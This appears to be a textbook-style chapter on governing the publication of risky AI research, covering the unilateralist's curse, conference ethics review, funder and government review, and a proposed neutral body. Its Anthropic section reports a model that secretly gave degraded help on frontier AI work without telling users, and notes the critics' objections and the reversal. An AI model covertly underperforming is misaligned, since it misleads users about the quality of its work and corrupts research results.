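In a safety review, two reviewers who apply the same rules to the same paper may still disagree, because they know different things and have different interests. If the university team wanted someone else to judge whether it should publish its cheaper training method, it could ask other researchers, an AI company, the agency that funded the work or a government office.

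| Decider | What it knows | Whom it can bind | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and their conferences | How the method works and how close other teams are | Authors who want a place at the conference | Credit for discoveries, and freedom from outside control |
| Companies | What their unreleased models can do and what customers ask for | Their staff and customers | Sales and a lead over competitors |
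| Funders | The research plan, before work starts | People who take their money | Successful projects and a good reputation |
| Governments | Intelligence about attackers, but often little about a new method | Everyone under their law | National security, and influence over companies |

### The unilateralist's curse

At present the team can publish without anyone's agreement, and so can any other group that discovers the same method. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each member of a group can act alone, the action happens as soon as one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them want to keep the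 discovery secret, but one mentions it at a conference.

A harmful method can get published even if every group that discovers it is careful. Suppose ten groups independently discover a method that would do more harm than good if published, and each has only a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 30 groups, it would be about 96%.

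Real groups read the same papers and share many assumptions, so they will often be right or wrong together. This makes the curse weaker than the example suggests. If all ten groups made exactly the same judgement, the chance of a mistake would stay at 10%.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that the groups pool their evidence before anyone acts. A group that can't do this should at least distrust its own optimism, because if it alone wants to publish, it is probably the one that is mistaken. Or it can defer to the majority or to an institution. In 1939 Fermi deferred to colleagues who wanted to delay publication, but Joliot's team in Paris published anyway. In the example, requiring at least six of the ten groups to agree would cut the chance of harmful publication to about 0.015%. But to hold such a vote, the groups would have to tell their competitors about unpublished work, which few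 of them would want to do.

### What conferences ask of authors

AI researchers already make some decisions together through their conferences. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the two leading machine learning conferences, began requiring authors to submit a statement about the possible effects of their work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that ethics advisers also reviewed some papers and that the conference rejected four on ethical grounds.

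NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist the following year. In later versions, authors answer questions about possible harms to society and about safeguards for any data or models with a high risk of misuse. Reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who advise the people deciding whether to accept it. ICML, the other leading conference, later began requiring impact statements, but authors who see nothing that needs special discussion can use a standard sentence it provides.

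These questions may make authors think about misuse for the first time, which nobody had made the drug-discovery team do. But they are a weak control on publication. Many authors post a paper online before they submit it, so a rejection denies them prestige without keeping the method from anyone. A company that wants to keep its method secret doesn't submit a paper, so the ethics reviewers never see the method.

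In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of their survey. Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it, though only 20% agreed strongly. The question was about serious discussion within the institution, so the result does not show that most researchers would let an outsider block a paper.

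Of the respondents, 84% said that authors must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. They mostly thought that authors should be encouraged, but not required, to share code and training data. Academic and industry researchers gave similar answers. These views fit a policy of open papers and restricted weights. However, the survey took place three years before ChatGPT appeared, and some respondents may have changed their minds.

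*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving researchers' institutions much more power, mainly out of concern about military uses and surveillance. Conferences and online repositories would require disclosure from authors and enforce conditions on how others use the work. The paper argues that forms alone can make matters worse, because an institution may treat a completed form as proof that it has acted responsibly. Universities would therefore also create committees that could veto a transfer or deployment when there is a credible risk, and funders would make enforceable safeguards a condition of their grants. The committees would follow set thresholds, hear appeals and protect objecting staff from retaliation.

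Sahoo and colleagues use a simple model to explain why voluntary restraint fails. Each institution chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1, while its competitors average *s*. With the model's standard values, its payoff is

0.8 × (1 − *r*) × *s* + 0.3 × *r* − 0.6 × *r*².

The first term is what the institution gains by accepting work that more cautious competitors refuse, the second is the credit it gets for behaving ethically, and the third is what it loses by showing restraint. The institution does best by choosing *r* = (0.3 − 0.8*s*) / 1.2. If all institutions reason this way, they settle at *r* = 0.15, which is close to no restraint. A veto raises *r* to whatever level the rule requires. The numbers are invented and the model assumes that everyone obeys the veto, so the model illustrates the argument but doesn't test it.

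The proposed veto could stop a university from handing unpublished weights to a weapons company. It does not cover inquiry or publication, so the company could still read the university team's paper and use the method.

### Anthropic's limits on AI research

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with a 319-page system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety. In one paragraph of the card, Anthropic disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic has since replaced the wording, but Willison (2026) preserves the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The original paragraph's examples of restricted work were pretraining systems, the infrastructure for training a model across many machines, and AI chip design.

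If someone asked for risky help with biology or hacking, Fable 5 passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. If someone asked for help with frontier AI development, Fable 5 would still have answered, but Anthropic would have made the answer worse, and the user would not have known. Anthropic could have changed the user's prompt, adjusted the model's internal activity as it ran, or slightly retrained the model. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

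Anthropic's stated reason was safety. The revised version of its *System Card* (2026) repeats a concern from an earlier risk report that its models could help other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic says it is uncertain how severe this risk is. It also says that its terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical limit also works against those most willing to break the terms.

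Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes three of the best-known critics:

- Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and had recently led work at the research institute AI2, called the hidden loss of access "appalling" and Anthropic "anti-science".
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". He thought it greatly strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to justify a monopoly.
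- Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research. The frontier would therefore keep advancing, he argued, while the imbalance of power grew.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user is misaligned by definition. He also asked why Anthropic had not used the visible method it already had for biology and hacking. He concluded from this difference in treatment that the limit on AI development had more to do with protecting Anthropic's lead.

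Anthropic gave way late on 10 June, the day after the release, and apologised. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explained that it had chosen a hidden safeguard to release the model quickly, because users can test a visible one for weaknesses and developers need time to make it robust. It added that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and wrongly affects fewer people. From that week, Fable 5 would visibly pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and software developers using the model through its programming interface would receive a reason for each refusal.

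The change ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, accepted that he could now test whether the limit affected his work. He still wanted a programme to give academics and non-profit researchers full access because, he argued, science depends on independent people evaluating each other's ideas and cannot advance inside one company. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic's right to stop others from using its models to develop frontier models, even if its reason is partly commercial. It calls the original secrecy a serious mistake.

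The objection to secrecy seems decisive. If the university team had asked Fable 5 to write the code for its training experiment, and the model had produced a poor version without telling them, the team might have concluded that its method did not work and abandoned it, or published a false result. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also worried academics could no longer measure the model's abilities reliably. With a visible limit, researchers at least know which model they are testing.

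Howard's objection is harder to settle. Anthropic treats frontier AI development as too sensitive to help outsiders with, yet its own staff used Mythos 5, the same underlying model, extensively before its release. The company could answer that if it stopped alone, less careful competitors would catch up. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic gave much the same reason that month for supporting a coordinated slowdown but not a unilateral one. That answer is reasonable if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors. But Anthropic is poorly placed to judge that, and a heading in its system card calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards".

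The critics had interests as well. Lambert works on open models that compete with closed ones. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reports that Ball took a job at OpenAI soon afterwards. These interests do not make their arguments wrong, but they do mean that few people in the dispute had both enough expertise to judge the restriction and nothing to gain from the outcome.

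A company's rules also apply only to people who use its products. A large competitor can use its own model to improve its training systems, and other developers can download an open one. The restriction therefore most affects academics who want the best available model but cannot train one, although they are probably not the developers Anthropic was most worried about. Limits agreed between companies would cover more laboratories, but outsiders would still have no say in the decision.

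### What a funder can require

A funder can ask about harm before a project starts. Stanford University tried this in 2020 with the Ethics and Society Review, a panel attached to one of its AI grant programmes. The panel considered what the research might do to society, whereas an ethics board for human subjects considers the people who take part in a study.

Applicants described the possible harms of their project and how they would reduce them. The programme first chose proposals on scientific merit. Panel members from several disciplines then read the applicants' statements and could ask for changes or discuss the project with the researchers. The programme released the money only after the team completed this review.

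Michael Bernstein and colleagues on the Stanford team published the first year's results in 2021. The panel had considered 41 proposals, and its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to include affected people in the research plan, dual use (the potential for both benefit and harm) and unrepresentative data. Of the participating researchers surveyed, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

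These are promising results for a cheap procedure, but they measure researchers' opinions of it, and researchers who hope for another grant may hold back criticism of a condition of their last one. Without a comparison group, the team could not show that the changes prevented any harm. A project can also turn out differently from its proposal. If our team had set out to study memory use and discovered the cheaper training method halfway through, its original statement would not have mentioned that method.

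Funders have conflicts of interest too. A grant agency wants the research it chose to succeed, and the scientists who advise it may be the applicants' friends or competitors. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that American funders protect academic freedom and limit politicians' influence by leaving oversight to committees of researchers, but think this gives too much authority to people who are not objective enough about the risks.

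The larger problem, which also weakens biology's rules, is that grant conditions do not bind companies that pay for their own research. Even if every public funder copied Stanford, their reviews would miss most frontier research.

### What a government can require

China's government has closed part of this gap by making ethics review a legal duty for companies as well as universities. In 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the rules, which took effect that December. An organisation must set up a review committee if its research involves ethically sensitive fields, including AI. The committee needs at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation, and normally has 30 days to decide.

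A short list of projects also needs a second review by outside experts, whom a government department or local authority organises. Three of the seven entries concern AI or related technology:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms able to mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

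The government published a draft of more detailed rules for AI in August 2025.

The Chinese approach combines a short list with deadlines and applies to private laboratories, which American biologists have wanted for years. But a company's own committee still conducts the first review of its project. The list also shows that a government may treat influence on public opinion as a hazard. Under that entry, an algorithm that helps citizens organise a protest might need the same expert review as one that controls a dangerous machine. The university team's training method does not obviously fit any of the three entries.

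In the United States, the main complaint is that outsiders cannot see how officials decide. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British security research institute RUSI, criticises the classified threshold officials use in the voluntary review of new models. RUSI accepts that governments may need early access to a model and that developers have good reasons to offer different levels of access to different users, but it wants published criteria and a way to challenge a refusal.

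RUSI contrasts this with the EU AI Act, which sets out in public law when the European Commission's AI Office may demand information or evaluate a general-purpose model. The European system also has gaps. The accompanying code of practice promises outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term. But a developer that disagrees with the AI Office can read the law and argue about what it means.

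The US government may also be keeping the results secret. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials reportedly told the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations within days of President Trump's June order creating the review. If so, other researchers cannot check whether the government's tests are any good, and companies have no public record they can use to show that officials treated them differently from a competitor.

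RUSI worries most about capture, meaning that the government could come to shape what companies sell. Each company negotiates alone because the industry has no common standard for access. A company that refuses a "voluntary" request may lose contracts, while one that becomes a trusted partner gains an advantage over its competitors. The June licence letters showed that a request can also quickly become an order. A public standard would make this pressure easier for companies to resist, though it would not remove it.

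Companies and governments have begun to decide jointly who may do certain research. Anthropic said in July that its limits made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research, then announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it had worked with the US government to develop an access programme for biologists. This may be a sensible way to combine what a company knows about its model with what officials know about threats. But a scientist who is refused access will need to know whether the company or the government made the decision, and why, before she can appeal.

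### A neutral body

Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral arbiter that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their patrons. For AI, the arbiter should also not be a rival of the researchers. These conditions would rule out funders, who are patrons, and companies like Anthropic, which compete with the researchers. A security agency might not compete with them, but it has little reason to value publication, because it gets the blame for an attack and no credit for a discovery.

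An AI review body could be modelled on the proposed Pathogen Data Board. Its members would need to understand how AI models are trained, because Bloomfield and colleagues complain that research ethics committees often judge studies far outside their expertise. Most people with that knowledge work for AI companies or hope to. The body could exclude members from cases that involve their employers and limit how soon they may take a job with a company they have reviewed. It would also need a budget that neither a company nor a minister unhappy with its decisions could easily cut.

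The 2019 survey suggests that researchers might accept such a body. On a scale from 0 to 3, they gave scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations average trust scores above 2, higher than they gave any company or government. Respondents working in the United States gave the American military 0.73. But the American public trusted the military far more and the United Nations far less than researchers did, so a body that scientists consider neutral might not look neutral to voters. Sahoo and colleagues would go further and give binding votes to communities that AI systems may harm. These members would know things about surveillance that engineers do not, but they would need technical help to judge a paper on training methods.

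A single body would prevent the most optimistic group from deciding for everyone, but it could also block useful work. Suppose researchers make 100 discoveries, of which 95 would be useful if published and five would be harmful. Ten groups know of each discovery. As before, each group judges independently and is wrong 10% of the time. The central body is also wrong 10% of the time. The table shows the average results.

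| Rule | Useful discoveries published | Harmful discoveries published |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish | 95 | 3.3 |
| Any group may veto publication | 33 | 0 |
| One body decides | 85.5 | 0.5 |

Giving every group a veto is very damaging to science, because the most pessimistic group then decides. The central body does much better, but compared with free publication it still blocks 9.5 useful discoveries to stop 2.8 harmful ones. It is worth having only if the average harmful discovery does more than about three and a half times as much harm as the average useful one does good. That is much more plausible for a method of making a pandemic virus than for a slightly better way to write spam.

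The result depends heavily on which work the body reviews. If it reviewed only a category in which half the discoveries were harmful, it would block about 28 harmful discoveries and five useful ones out of every 100. A body that reviews only a short list of high-risk work can therefore stop far more harmful discoveries for each useful one it blocks than a body that reviews the whole field.

A real body's mistakes would probably be systematic. If it adopted an overcautious rule, it would apply the rule to every paper, and authors would have nowhere else to go. It would also have a reason to be overcautious, because the damage from a paper it wrongly approved would be easier to see than the discoveries a blocked paper would have led to. The deadlines and independent appeals that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would help. So would a rule that every restriction expires unless the body renews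 it, and a requirement to publish the reasons for refusals once the danger has passed.

A national body also has no power over groups in other countries. If three of the ten groups in the earlier example worked abroad and could still publish alone, a national body would reduce the chance of a harmful discovery being published from 65% to about 34%. Most of the remaining risk would come from those three groups. Only an agreement between governments or between the researchers could cover them.
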